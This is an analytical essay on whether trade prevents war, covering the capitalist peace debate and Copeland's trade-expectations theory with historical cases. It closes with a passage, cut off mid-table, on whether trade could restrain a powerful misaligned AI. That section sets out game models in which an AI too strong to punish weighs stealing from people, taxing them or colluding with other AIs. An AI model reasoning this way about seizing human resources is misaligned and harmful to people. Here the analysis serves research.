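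Dafoe and Kelsey chose crises in which, according to the theory, officials had the most reason to consider markets. If officials gave little thought to markets in those crises, they probably gave even less in ordinary disputes. Dafoe and Kelsey concluded that market signals might play a part in major conflicts but were unlikely to explain much of the relationship between open capital markets and peace.

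Six cases cannot show how often such signals work, and leaders may respond to a market panic without mentioning it in writing. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because many of the disputes in the data are too small to move a stock market or a currency. Gartzke and Hewitt (2010), in *International Crises and the Capitalist Peace*, also observe that some conflicts result from accidents by subordinates rather than decisions by national leaders. A better signal between leaders could not prevent a local commander from firing at the wrong boat, although it might help the two governments end the dispute quickly.

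Dafoe and Kelsey did not dispute that financially open countries have fewer conflicts, but they suggested that these countries might be peaceful for other reasons. For instance, a government that depends on foreign lenders may avoid conflict because it fears higher borrowing costs, whether or not its opponents learn anything from those costs. This would be an opportunity cost, like the loss of trade. If capital markets keep the peace in this way, the capitalist peace is closer to the older liberal argument than Gartzke intended.

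### Private property and free trade

Other researchers attribute capitalism's peaceful effect to institutions within countries. McDonald (2009), in *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, argues that private property and competitive markets have promoted peace over the past two centuries, and that their effect has been stronger than democracy's.

Private property matters in this theory because it makes governments depend on their citizens for money. A government that owns oil fields, mines or railways can use their income to pay for an army without raising taxes, so it has less need for public support. Where most property is private, the government has to tax people who may object to paying for a war.

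Competitive markets limit what a government can offer its supporters. A leader can use tariffs to protect particular domestic industries from foreign rivals in return for their political support, including support for an aggressive foreign policy. These industries may welcome a conflict that keeps foreign goods out. When trade is free, leaders have fewer such favors to give, and more companies depend on good relations with other countries.

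McDonald thus distinguishes free trade from a large volume of trade. Two big neighbors may trade heavily despite high tariffs, while two small and distant countries with no tariffs may hardly trade at all. Most of the studies that find a commercial peace use trade volume as their measure. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham, in a review quoted by McDonald's publisher, says the argument helps explain when trade preserves peace, because the effect depends on whether each state has liberal trade rules.

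The First World War is one of McDonald's main cases. Germany and Russia were important trading partners in 1914, which is hard to explain if a large volume of trade prevents war. But both protected domestic producers with tariffs, and both had large state-owned railways. If McDonald is right, we should not expect their trade to have restrained them very much. He also applies his theory to the friendship between Britain and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century and to the conflict across the Taiwan Strait.

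The range of cases is a strength, since Gartzke's data begin in 1950 and cover little besides the Cold War. But governments choose their tariffs and what to own. A government preparing for war may nationalize railways to move troops and protect farmers with tariffs to secure its food supply. Protection and state ownership would then be signs of a coming war as well as possible causes of it.

### Economies based on contracts

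Michael Mousseau also starts from institutions within countries, but he thinks they change what ordinary people want. In *Capitalist Development and Civil War* (2012), he defines a market-capitalist economy as one in which most citizens normally earn their living through contracts in the market. In other economies, people rely more on relatives, patrons or political bosses for work and protection, so they have reason to be loyal to their own group and suspicious of others.

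People who live by contracts need strangers who are able to buy from them, employ them and keep promises, so they benefit when outsiders are free, prosperous and subject to reliable laws. Mousseau argues that this creates a general preference for peace and for the democratic rule of law, which would explain why democracy and peace often occur together without either causing the other.

Researchers cannot count every contract in a country, so Mousseau has used spending on life insurance as an indicator of how common contracts are. A policy pays out only after the buyer has died, so the buyer has to trust a company of strangers to honor it. But spending on life insurance also depends on income, age and public pensions, and it may be low in a country where people make many other kinds of contracts.

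In his chapter in *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (2013), Mousseau reports his earlier finding that countries with contract-based economies had fought no fatal conflicts with each other in the modern era. Democracy had no significant effect once he accounted for these economies. In his 2012 study, such countries also had no civil wars, insurgencies or rebellions between 1961 and 2001.

A record of no fatal conflicts between contract-based economies is stronger evidence the more conflicts we would otherwise expect. Suppose other pairs of countries have one fatal conflict per 1,000 dyad-years. In 2,000 dyad-years, we would expect two among contract-based economies, and there would be about a 14 percent chance of seeing none even if they were no more peaceful than other countries. In 10,000 dyad-years, we would expect ten, and seeing none by chance would be extremely unlikely. But countries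 with extensive private insurance are also mostly rich, and many were allies of the United States, so we can't tell from even a long record of peace which of these was responsible.

The 2012 study addresses part of this problem with Granger tests. It finds that market capitalism predicts later income growth, but income does not predict later market capitalism. This is some evidence that contracts are more than a by-product of wealth, although such tests can miss a common cause of both.

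Mousseau's chapter also records objections from democratic peace researchers. Russett suggested that democracy might regain its effect if the model allowed for differences between regimes, and Dafoe did not find contracts a compelling explanation. *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of a joint reply by Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, reports that the effect of democracy survived when they corrected faults in how Mousseau had coded and filled in missing data. This dispute over contracts and democracy leaves open whether either could account for the effect of trade.

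### Telling trade and capitalism apart

Western countries after 1950 generally had heavy trade, open finance, private property and extensive contracts at the same time. A regression that includes all of these has few cases in which one is present without the others. It would be more informative to find changes that affect only one of them. The theories make different predictions about how such changes would affect the risk of conflict between two countries:

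| Change in both countries | Oneal and Russett | Gartzke | McDonald | Mousseau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper transport increases their trade | Lower risk | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| They remove controls on capital | Little change | Lower risk | Little change | Little change |
| They sell state-owned companies | Little change | Little change | Lower risk | Little change |
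| More citizens come to live by contracts | Little change | Little change | Little change | Lower risk |

Of these changes, only the increase in trade has a good natural experiment. Cheaper air transport increased trade without requiring governments to open their capital markets or sell their railways, and Feng and colleagues found that the additional trade reduced conflict. This is stronger evidence that trade reduces conflict than Gartzke's regression is that it doesn't. It does not completely separate trade from capitalism, because the added trade can also make countries richer. Some of the reduction in conflict may therefore come from the development that Gartzke considers important, but trade would still have caused that development.

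## Does the expectation of losing trade lead to war?

Most studies of the commercial peace measure how much two countries trade now or traded recently. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that leaders care more about whether they will be able to trade in the future. He set out this theory in an article (1996) and a book (2015), both called *Economic Interdependence and War*. In his view, dependence on trade encourages peace while leaders expect their access to last, and pushes them toward war when they expect to lose it. His case studies show that this fear has influenced some decisions for war, most clearly Japan's in 1941, but not how often it leads to war, because most of the periods he studied ended in a crisis and nobody has found a good way to measure what leaders expect.

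### Gains from trade and the cost of losing it

Liberals usually count what a state gains from trade, while realists worry about what it would suffer if its partner cut it off. Copeland adds the two together to measure the state's dependence. He repeated his book's main example when McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debated the book with him in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. States X and Y each have a GDP of 100 before they trade. Trade raises Y's GDP to 110, but Y's economy becomes more specialized and starts to rely on X's goods. If X later stops trading, Y's GDP drops to 85, so Y's dependence is 25. Trade raises X's GDP only to 107, and it would fall to 95 if trade stopped, so X's dependence is 12.

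With these numbers, Y should hesitate to trade if it doubts that X is reliable. If the chance of a cut-off is above 40 percent, Y can expect a lower GDP with trade than without it.

Copeland expects the more dependent state to determine the risk of war, because it has more to fear from losing trade. Oneal and Russett's weak-link measure assumes that the less dependent state determines it. If trade between two countries is worth 10 percent of one's GDP and 0.5 percent of the other's, Copeland would expect the risk to depend on whether the first country's leaders think they will keep that trade.

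A simpler set of numbers shows why expectations matter. Suppose that trade is worth 10 a year to a state, a cut-off would cost it 5 a year, and a war would be worth 1 a year after subtracting the costs of fighting. If p is the chance of a cut-off:

value of peace = (1 − p) × 10 − p × 5 = 10 − 15p

| Chance of a cut-off | Value of peace | Value of war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 1 | Peace |
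| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Neither is better |
| 0.8 | −2 | 1 | War |

The state trades the same amount today in all three rows, so a researcher who recorded only its present trade would see no difference between them.

This argument differs from the usual liberal one because it includes the cost of a cut-off as well as the lost gains from trade. Suppose war is worth −3 a year and peace without trade is worth zero, so a state that doesn't trade would never choose war. If a cut-off only took away the gains from trade, peace would still be worth at least zero, and a trading state wouldn't fight either. But suppose trade is worth 10 a year, and a cut-off is 90 percent likely and would cost the state 5 a year. The expected value of peace is then −3.5, which is worse than war, so depending on its partner has given the state a reason to fight.

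Greater dependence also makes peace worth more when a cut-off is unlikely and less when it is likely. If the gains from trade and the cost of losing it both double, the value of peace rises to 17 when the chance of a cut-off is 0.1 and falls to −4 when it is 0.8.

Patrick Shea, one of the roundtable's reviewers, objected that a state can undo its specialization. Y could rebuild the industries it had given up, so its GDP should eventually return to 100. Copeland replied that Y's rivals would keep growing while it recovered. If they reach 120, 130 and 115 by the time Y returns to 100, Y will be weaker than all of them. If all four started at 100, Y's share of their combined GDP would fall from 25 to 21.5 percent. This is a good answer for a great power that fears its neighbors, but it matters less to a country with no serious rivals.

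Shea also pointed out that the theory sets no limit on how far ahead leaders look. Copeland assumes they value the future as much as the present. A leader who thinks mainly about the next few years would not start a destructive war over a loss of trade expected in twenty years. Copeland accepts that some leaders are shortsighted and says researchers can relax the assumption when they study particular cases.

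### How leaders come to expect a cut-off

Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six developments that Copeland thinks can make a state doubt that its partner will keep trading with it. Three involve other countries. The dependent state may quarrel with another great power, a small country that both partners need may become unstable, or another great power may move against a third country. Any of these can lead the partner to restrict trade, even if the two had no dispute with each other. In the other three, the partner fears the dependent state's economic growth, runs short of raw materials, or has a legislature that rejects its leaders' trade policy.

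The United States gave the Soviet Union a reason for this last kind of doubt in the early 1970s. The Nixon administration offered better terms of trade as part of détente, the easing of Cold War tensions. Congress made those terms conditional on freer emigration and also limited government loans to the Soviet Union, and Moscow rejected the arrangement in January 1975. Copeland argues that the hope of future trade had encouraged Soviet moderation, and that the fight in Congress destroyed that hope and contributed to renewed hostility. The two countries had never traded very much, so actual trade levels would explain little of the change.

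Expectations can also worsen because each side tries to protect itself, which Copeland calls the trade-security dilemma. In the example above, suppose the chance of a cut-off is 0.3, so peace is worth 5.5 a year. The dependent state builds a larger navy to protect its shipping. Its partner sees this as a threat and restricts some exports, which raises the chance of a full cut-off to 0.5 and lowers the value of peace to 2.5. The dependent state then occupies a neighboring mining region to secure its supplies, and its partner responds with more restrictions. Once the chance of a cut-off reaches 0.7, peace is worth −0.5 and war looks better, even though both governments may have acted only as a precaution.

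The partner could stop this spiral by promising to keep trading, but it can't guarantee what it will do once circumstances change, which is known as a commitment problem. Copeland thinks that the partner can still build a reputation for reliability, and that leaders who understand the danger of a spiral often hold back. These qualifications make the theory more realistic but harder to disprove, because the same fear of a cut-off can make one government more cautious and another more aggressive. Copeland says that we can tell which to expect only from the details of each situation.

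Richard Maass, another reviewer, asked why the less dependent state would trade at all if trade strengthens a potential rival. Copeland answered that it gains influence, because the rival will behave better to keep the trade. His example is American trade with China from 1985 to 2010. But the less dependent state has this influence only because, as the rival knows, it can threaten to cut off trade.

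### Forty periods of great-power conflict

Copeland looked in historical documents for evidence of leaders' expectations about trade. He examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991, most of which led to a crisis or war between great powers, though some covered the end of a rivalry. He started a new period when the risk of war changed dramatically, when the dispute moved to a different region, or when events were largely independent of what had come before. Under these rules, the Napoleonic Wars count as one period and the Cold War as eleven.

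For each period, he first asked whether economic interdependence had played an important part, and found that it had in 30 of them. He then judged which theories at least partly explained the leaders' decisions, and could credit more than one theory for the same period.

| Theory | Periods explained | Share of all 40 | Share of the 30 involving interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 26 | 65% | 87% |
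| Economic realism | 11 | 28% | 37% |
| Liberal opportunity cost | 3 | 7% | 10% |

(The numbers of periods are inferred from Copeland's percentages.) Economic realism is Copeland's name for the view that dependent states assume the worst and seize what they need whenever they get a good chance.

Fordham doubted that one scholar could master the documents for so many cases. He noted that the book covers the European wars of 1792 to 1801 in a few sentences, relying on two works by other political scientists. The book also doesn't explicitly define a great power, and it counts China as one in its wars with Japan but not in the Korean War. Copeland replied that he had been brief only about the ten periods that had little to do with trade, and had accepted historians' consensus on those. He was willing to drop the two wars between China and Japan, because neither had counted in his theory's favor.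 Without them, the theory would explain 26 of 38 periods, or 68 percent.

That answers the suspicion that the choice of cases favored Copeland's theory here, but it does not make the coding more reliable. Copeland decided what each leader had expected, already knowing how each period had ended. Another reader, given the same documents without the outcomes, might code those expectations differently.

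The choice of periods creates a bigger problem, because the 40 leave out countries that traded heavily and had no crisis. Fordham gives the example of Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895 and 1896. Such cases are the best evidence for the liberal claim that trade prevents wars, and Morelli and Sonno conclude that the tally is biased against liberal theory.

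The missing cases also make it hard to judge Copeland's own theory. Suppose that leaders feared losing trade before 26 of 30 crises, and that there were another 170 periods without a crisis. The importance of this fear depends on how common it was in the quiet periods:

| Quiet periods in which leaders feared losing trade | Risk of a crisis with the fear | Risk of a crisis without it |
|---|---|---|
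| 20 percent (34 of 170) | 26 in 60, or 43% | 4 in 140, or 3% |
| 80 percent (136 of 170) | 26 in 162, or 16% | 4 in 38, or 11% |

Copeland's tally doesn't show how much the fear of losing trade raised the risk of a crisis, because that depends on how common the fear was in quiet periods. The fear multiplied the risk by about fifteen if it was rare in those periods, but by only about one and a half if it was common.

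He tried to reduce this problem by also studying the years before each crisis, to see whether tension rose as expectations worsened. This helps because it compares the same governments at different times. But Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, points out that trade may prevent war earlier, by keeping states from becoming rivals. Studying only countries that were already rivals can't reveal that effect.

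### Japan in 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Japanese leaders tried three rounds of diplomacy that year to restore the trade. According to Copeland, they moved decisively toward war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

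In Copeland's reading, Japanese leaders thought they would probably lose a war but that peace would be worse, because the United States and the Soviet Union had their own oil and would keep growing while Japan fell behind. This resembles the version of the example in which war is worth −3 and peace is worth even less.

Shea asked why Japan had not attacked before the embargo if it was worried about the future. Trade had already ended by the time Japan attacked in December, so a theory about the absence of trade might explain the war equally well. Copeland can reasonably answer that Japan's decision depended on whether its leaders expected trade to resume. They kept negotiating while they thought oil shipments might start again, and they chose war after they gave up hope.

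However, Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its own expansion provoked the American embargo. Fordham adds that assassinations and other pressures had removed many moderates from Japanese politics. Leaders with less ambitious goals might have accepted American terms. Copeland responds that Japanese leaders still held differing views in 1941, and that supporters of a deal prevailed in each round of negotiations.

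Copeland also argues, more controversially, that Roosevelt kept the embargo because he expected Japan to use American oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was struggling to survive a German invasion. If he is right, restoring the trade would have prevented a war between Japan and the United States in December, but Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union instead. In that case, the fear of losing trade would explain Japan's choice of enemy better than its decision to go to war.

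### Germany in 1914

Just before the First World War, Germany traded heavily with the countries it was about to fight. Britain was its largest export market, and Germany supplied almost half of Russia's imports. The war therefore looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that existing trade prevents war.

Copeland says German leaders had been pessimistic about future trade since about 1900 because they believed other powers were restricting it or preparing to. German industry needed more and more imported raw materials, and Germany's rivals controlled large empires. In 1903, Joseph Chamberlain began campaigning in Britain for tariffs that would favor the empire over foreign countries. Germany's commercial treaty with Russia was due to expire in 1917. German leaders had good reason to worry, but they could not be certain that trade would be restricted. British voters rejected Chamberlain's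 program in 1906, and Britain still had free trade when the war began.

The fear of losing trade is also difficult to separate from the fear of Russia's army. In his earlier book *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argued that German leaders wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. There is direct evidence for this. In the spring of 1914, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. The best-known statement of Germany's economic aims is the September Program, in which the government considered a customs union across central Europe and the annexation of French ore fields. But officials drew it up about a month after the war started, so it may show what they hoped to gain from the war rather than why they started it.

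Maass makes a related criticism of the whole book. In Copeland's theory, trade matters because it affects a state's security, but armies and alliances also affect security, and the theory covers them much less. Even if German leaders worried about both trade and Russia, we can't tell how much their worry about trade contributed to war.

Jack Snyder traces Germany's fears to its own domestic politics. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he argued that German landowners and heavy industry supported each other's demands. Landowners got tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia, and industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Germany thus helped create the hostile coalition that its leaders complained about. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), a review of Copeland's book, Snyder acknowledges considerable evidence for both the liberal and the realist view of trade.

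Snyder's earlier account of Germany and Copeland's can both be partly right. German leaders may have sincerely expected to lose access to trade, and their own policies may have made that loss more likely. But if Copeland is right, Britain and Russia might have reduced the danger by guaranteeing Germany's access to markets. A guarantee would have achieved less if Snyder is right, because the same domestic groups would probably have gone on demanding tariffs and battleships.

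Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, examine where the First World War began rather than why Germany joined it. They argue that the highly integrated powers of Western Europe generally settled their crises peacefully, while crises between the less integrated powers of Eastern Europe regularly turned violent. Alliances then drew the Western powers into a war that began in the East. By trying to make their commitments more credible, Western governments gave more control over events to the allies with the least to lose economically.

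Relations between Austria-Hungary and Serbia fit this account. Austria-Hungary bought most of Serbia's exports until 1906, when it closed its border to Serbian livestock. Serbia found other buyers, and by 1914 the two countries had much less trade to lose. Germany and Russia fit less well, because they traded heavily across the same divide between East and West and still went to war.

Copeland's most important disagreement with Gartzke and Lupu is about German intentions. On July 5 and 6, 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even at the risk of war with Russia. If German leaders saw the crisis as a chance to fight a war they already wanted, then Germany chose war despite being highly integrated through trade, and the alliance only provided the occasion. If they were mainly trying to save their ally and hoped to keep the war small, Gartzke and Lupu have the better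 explanation.

Mulligan and Levy argue in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* that economic ties contributed to both the long peace and its end. The great powers competed through loans and trade deals as well as military force, and a general war would have been very costly for them. But interdependence also helped create conditions that made such a war more likely after 1911. Writing about his book *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, Mulligan describes how governments brought military threats into their economic relations, which led others to respond in kind. This process is close to Copeland's spiral, but Mulligan's belief that none of the leaders wanted a general war contradicts Copeland's claim that Germany deliberately chose to fight.

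According to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum in which Copeland took part, scholars still cannot agree on what happened in 1914, so it is no surprise that leaders at the time misunderstood one another. The case supports Copeland's theory only if German leaders chose a major war and did so partly because they feared for their trade, and both claims remain in dispute.

### Did fear of losing trade come first?

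Hostility both reduces trade and leads to war, so a leader may correctly expect to lose trade before a war that this expectation did little to cause. Gartzke considers this problem a serious weakness of Copeland's book and thinks Copeland dismisses it too easily.

The best evidence for Copeland would therefore be a loss of trade unrelated to existing hostility. He mentions the American Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which he thinks made Japan more pessimistic about trade. Congress passed it mostly to protect American producers, so it is closer to such a case than the 1941 embargo. But the tariff hurt many countries, and most did not start wars. At most, it made war more likely in a country that had other reasons for expansion.

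Gartzke also thinks the theory depends on where leaders get their beliefs, and that Copeland says too little about this. Two governments can look at the same trade and draw opposite conclusions. If one of them wrongly expects a cut-off, they may fight even though both would have gained from continued trade. Leaders can also be too optimistic, as Russia's leaders apparently were about European sanctions when they invaded Ukraine in 2022.

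Another difficulty arises if both sides predict the future correctly. When trade will make one country stronger relative to the other, the second has a reason to dislike that future, so good expectations on one side may mean bad expectations on the other. Copeland's best answer is the one he gave Maass, that the country falling behind accepts its loss in return for influence.

A historian who knows that a war occurred may give too much weight to pessimistic remarks made before it. Leaders who want a war for other reasons may talk about lost markets to justify it. Copeland can best answer these objections where the records show opinions changing over time. For Japan, he uses the minutes of leaders' conferences from June 1940 to November 1941, which recorded the leaders' views before anyone knew the outcome. The evidence on Germany's economic motives is much less direct.

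Fordham and Gartzke each argue that Copeland's idea departs less from liberalism than he claims. In their view, an opportunity cost is always a future loss that a government expects. Researchers estimate that loss from present trade because they have no better measure, so a theory of trade expectations is a more accurate way to measure the same cost. Copeland replies that liberals leave out the cost of adjusting to a cut-off in trade, and that the leaders in his theory care about national security rather than their citizens' welfare.

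Copeland is right that the cost of adjustment makes a difference, as the example with a war worth −3 shows. But the disagreement affects his tally, which counts three periods as support for liberal theory and 26 as support for his own. If liberal theory can also include expected trade, some of those 26 periods would support it too. The large gap partly reflects how narrowly he defined liberal theory.

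### Can statistics measure expectations?

Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory in their 2001 study, which also examined whether past trade predicts peace. They assumed that leaders expect recent trends to continue. Using their seven-year model for 1885 to 1992, they compared three pairs of neighboring countries whose trade had reached the same level, 1.25 percent of the larger economy's GDP. If Copeland is right, the pair whose trade had been falling should be the most likely to come into conflict.

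| Trade over the previous seven years | Annual risk of a fatal dispute |
|---|---|
| Steady at 1.25% of GDP | 0.58% |
| Rising from zero to 1.25% | 0.61% |
| Falling from 2.5% to 1.25% | 0.55% |

The differences are tiny, and they are the opposite of what Copeland's theory predicts. Among 1,000 pairs of countries, there would be about one fewer fatal dispute every two years when trade was falling than when it was rising. Oneal and Russett concluded that trade expectations, at least as they had measured them, were not an important cause of violence.

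Their test has a flaw, however, because the pair with falling trade had traded much more than the others over the seven years as a whole. If a long history of trade reduces conflict, as Oneal and Russett believe, that history could hide any danger from the decline. Similarly, the pair with rising trade had traded less overall, which could hide any benefit from the increase.

The trend in trade is also a poor guide to what leaders expect. German trade was growing before 1914, when Copeland finds that German leaders were pessimistic about future trade. Leaders may know that a treaty is about to expire or that a foreign legislature is considering a hostile bill before either affects trade figures. In the Cold War studies, rising trade was associated with fewer disputes, but the association disappeared once Russett and colleagues controlled for years of peace.

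Copeland instead reinterpreted other researchers' results. McDonald found that countries with low tariffs fight less, and Copeland suggests that a country's low tariffs make its trading partners more confident about future trade. He reads Mousseau's findings about contract-based economies in the same way. Morelli and Sonno agree that such results may be indirect evidence for his theory. But McDonald and Mousseau had their own explanations, which fit the results equally well. Gartzke also says that Copeland misread some of the published tables. Many of the models include interaction terms, which let one variable's effect depend on another variable, and Shea warns that the coefficients in a table can then mislead when read on their own. Copeland defends the results only as a first check before turning to the documents.

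Morelli and Sonno tried to do better by measuring conditions that might make a country afraid. They began with a measure of how much two countries depend on each other:

bilateral dependence = imports from each other / total imports of both countries

Morelli and Sonno used a measure of trade dependence in Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's analysis of 1950 to 2000. A pair of countries scores 1 if they trade only with each other and 0 if they do not trade at all. Greater dependence went with fewer disputes, which supports the liberal view more than Copeland's tally does. Barbieri's measure also compares trade with a partner to total trade rather than to GDP, but she found the opposite.

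Francesco Caselli, Morelli and Dominic Rohner had earlier found more conflict between neighbors when only one of them had oil, particularly if the oil was near the border. Morelli and Sonno reasoned that the country with the oil has cause to fear its neighbor. In their data, this inequality in oil raised the annual probability of conflict by 7.6 percentage points, while greater bilateral dependence still lowered it.

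Finally, they divided pairs of countries by how unequally the two relied on foreign parts and materials to make their exports. The data on these supply chains start in 1990, so the samples are much smaller.

| Reliance on foreign inputs | Effect of unequal oil | Effect of bilateral dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in both countries | +0.064 (standard error 0.040) | −0.0117 (0.0040) |
| Very different | +0.266 (0.076) | −0.0049 (0.0038) |

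Dependence significantly reduced conflict only when the two countries relied on foreign inputs to a similar degree. Morelli and Sonno see this as consistent with Copeland, because a more vulnerable country has more to fear. But the estimates for similarly and unequally dependent pairs differ by only 0.0068, with a standard error of about 0.0055 if we treat the samples as independent. Chance could easily produce a difference that large. The evidence that the effect of oil differs between the two groups is stronger, with a difference of about 0.20 and a standard error of 0.09.

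Morelli and Sonno call this part of their work preliminary, and it doesn't measure expectations directly. The inequalities they tested can cause fear in several ways. For example, a country with oil on its border may fear an invasion without worrying about trade at all. Oneal and Russett tested a trend that leaders may not have relied on. So the statistics neither confirm Copeland's theory nor rule it out.

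### The United States and China

Copeland's *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) applies the theory to American foreign policy from the Revolution to the present rivalry with China. He argues that American leaders have repeatedly taken a harder line, and sometimes gone to war, when they feared losing access to trade. These cases extend his evidence beyond the countries usually blamed for starting major wars, but most of the objections to the earlier book still apply because he again infers leaders' expectations from historical records.

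The theory implies that the amount of trade between China and the United States matters less than whether each government expects the other to keep that trade open. In the 2016 roundtable, Copeland used the theory to explain why the two countries had increased their trade since 1985 and mostly cooperated. In his account, the United States hoped to influence China, and China wanted to keep the benefits of trade.

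Both governments have since given each other more reason to worry. In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the equipment to make them. In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earth elements. Each government can describe its own measures as precautions, which is how a spiral begins in Copeland's theory. The danger would be greatest if Chinese leaders came to see the chip controls as the first step toward a general cut-off of trade. Taiwan adds to the danger because both countries rely on its chip factories and it is where they are most likely to fight.

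The comparison with earlier rivalries has limits. Gartzke and Lupu (2014), in *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war*, say that 1914 holds lessons for today only if economics and war are still related as they were then. Nuclear weapons alone could change the calculation. In the example, they would lower the value of war so far that it might not be worthwhile even for a state certain to be cut off from trade.

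If Copeland is right, the two governments could reduce the risk of war by keeping their restrictions narrow and making clear what they will continue to sell. If the restrictions result mainly from their rivalry over Taiwan and military power, such assurances would protect trade but do little to prevent war.

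## What has been argued about trade as a restraint on a powerful AI?

A few economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked whether trade could restrain a powerful AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that can pursue its own goals even when people oppose it. The question arises because developers can't yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Researchers call an AI misaligned if its goals differ from the ones people want it to have. Whatever the AI's goals are, money, materials and computing power would probably help it achieve them, and people own most of these things, which the AI could buy or take.

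Most of the arguments that a powerful AI would trade come from economic theory. The few writers who mention research on trade and war between states do so briefly. They also discuss different kinds of AI, and an AI that might lose a war has reasons to trade that an unbeatable one lacks.

### Would an AI have any reason to steal?

The most optimistic argument is that an AI could work for pay without sharing its employer's values, just as people can do a job well without caring about their employer's goals. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI would earn higher wages, so it would have even less need to seize anything, and people could live comfortably on the capital they already own.

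This argument depends on several premises. AIs must be able to own property and sell their labor. A takeover must be risky, for example because the plotters need allies who might expose them. Fighting must also waste resources that a compromise would save. Finally, AIs must have their own reasons to respect people's property. They might want stable laws so that they can plan ahead, and they might avoid robbing people who have become obsolete for fear of setting a precedent that would be used against them when they become obsolete themselves.

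That last premise matters most if AIs become stronger than people, because people could then no longer enforce the law themselves. But AIs could maintain reliable laws among themselves and still take what people own. Colonial governments often protected settlers' property while seizing land from the people already living there. An AI that could pass its goals on to its successor would also have less reason to fear becoming obsolete. The argument uses no data on states, and it relies on the law to deter theft, leaving trade as the alternative.

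Another optimistic argument is based on how creatures with conflicting goals usually treat each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them, and ignore most plankton. Rival criminal gangs usually do better by dividing a market than by destroying each other. If cooperation, avoidance and indifference are so common, the argument goes, they are also the most likely outcomes with AI. A more capable AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also cooperate with them or avoid them more easily.

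The evidence here is about animals and human groups, and it has the same weakness as studies of trade that include pairs like Paraguay and Laos, which have little to fight over. We can learn little from peace between people and plankton about what happens when two parties want the same thing. Animals whose land people wanted are a better comparison, and many of those have done badly. Greater ability probably also puts weaker groups at more risk. Weak groups often survive because destroying them would be difficult or damaging, and they lose that protection as the gap in strength grows.

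### A model of an AI that people cannot defeat

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes the case for restraint through a series of simple games. In these games, an AI that cares nothing for human welfare needs zinc, which people own. He begins with an AI that a government can punish, then removes people's protections one at a time. He relies on economic theory and uses no data on trade and war between states.

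In the starting case, the AI chooses between buying the zinc and stealing it. It gains most from a theft that goes unpunished, less from trade, and loses if people punish it, perhaps by limiting its electricity or computing power. People will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than letting the AI keep the zinc. If the AI knows they will, it trades. The threat of punishment protects people here, since the AI would steal whenever it could get away with it.

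**People can leave for a rival AI.** Now suppose that the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighboring areas. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can trade, steal everything, or take only part of the zinc and leave enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people leave permanently. Its payoffs in each period are:

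- S if it steals everything for the first time
- T if it takes only part
- s in each period after a full theft, when there is less to take
- E if it trades

Thompson assumes S > T > s > E. The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit received in the next period. A patient AI has a δ close to 1.

value of always taking part = T / (1 − δ)

value of stealing everything = S + δs / (1 − δ)

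Taking part is at least as good as stealing everything if δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s). With invented payoffs of 100 for S, 30 for T and 10 for s, δ must be at least 0.78. If δ is 0.9, taking part is worth 300 and stealing everything is worth 190. If δ is 0.7, taking part is worth 100 and stealing everything is worth 123, so the AI steals.

People's threat to leave for a rival AI works only if the rival would treat them better than the AI that has just robbed them. Thompson suggests a rival might want less zinc or be kinder, but this is an assumption. If the AIs agree not to compete, people have no rival to turn to.

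**A single AI has a lasting interest in what people produce.** Thompson argues that this gives the AI a reason not to take everything, even if people can't leave. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler gains from a productive population and therefore taxes it rather than plundering it. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to mine more zinc, so its later takings fall from T to s. The condition for restraint is the same as before. The AI might also commit itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more.

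Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can be restored from a backup. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to wait, however long its software could run. Patience can also encourage conflict, as in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, because a patient actor puts more value on the lasting benefits of victory.

In these two cases the AI never trades, because both T and s are larger than E. Both cases model limited theft, so they don't show that trade would restrain an AI. Thompson also applies the tax argument to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, so people could avoid catastrophe in this model and still live in permanent servitude.

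**People refuse to produce until the AI pays.** In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take zinc, so it has no stake in later production. It will steal everything if people mine a lot, so they mine only enough for their own needs. The AI can take that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will mine later. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

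Let E be what the AI gains from trade, I what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β its discount factor for the delay before it gets the zinc. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I / E. If trade is worth 25 and ignoring people is worth 20, β must be at least 0.8. If a better outside option raises the value of ignoring people to 24, β must be at least 0.96.

| Situation | Condition for restraint | Result for people if it holds | Result if it fails |
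|---|---|---|---|
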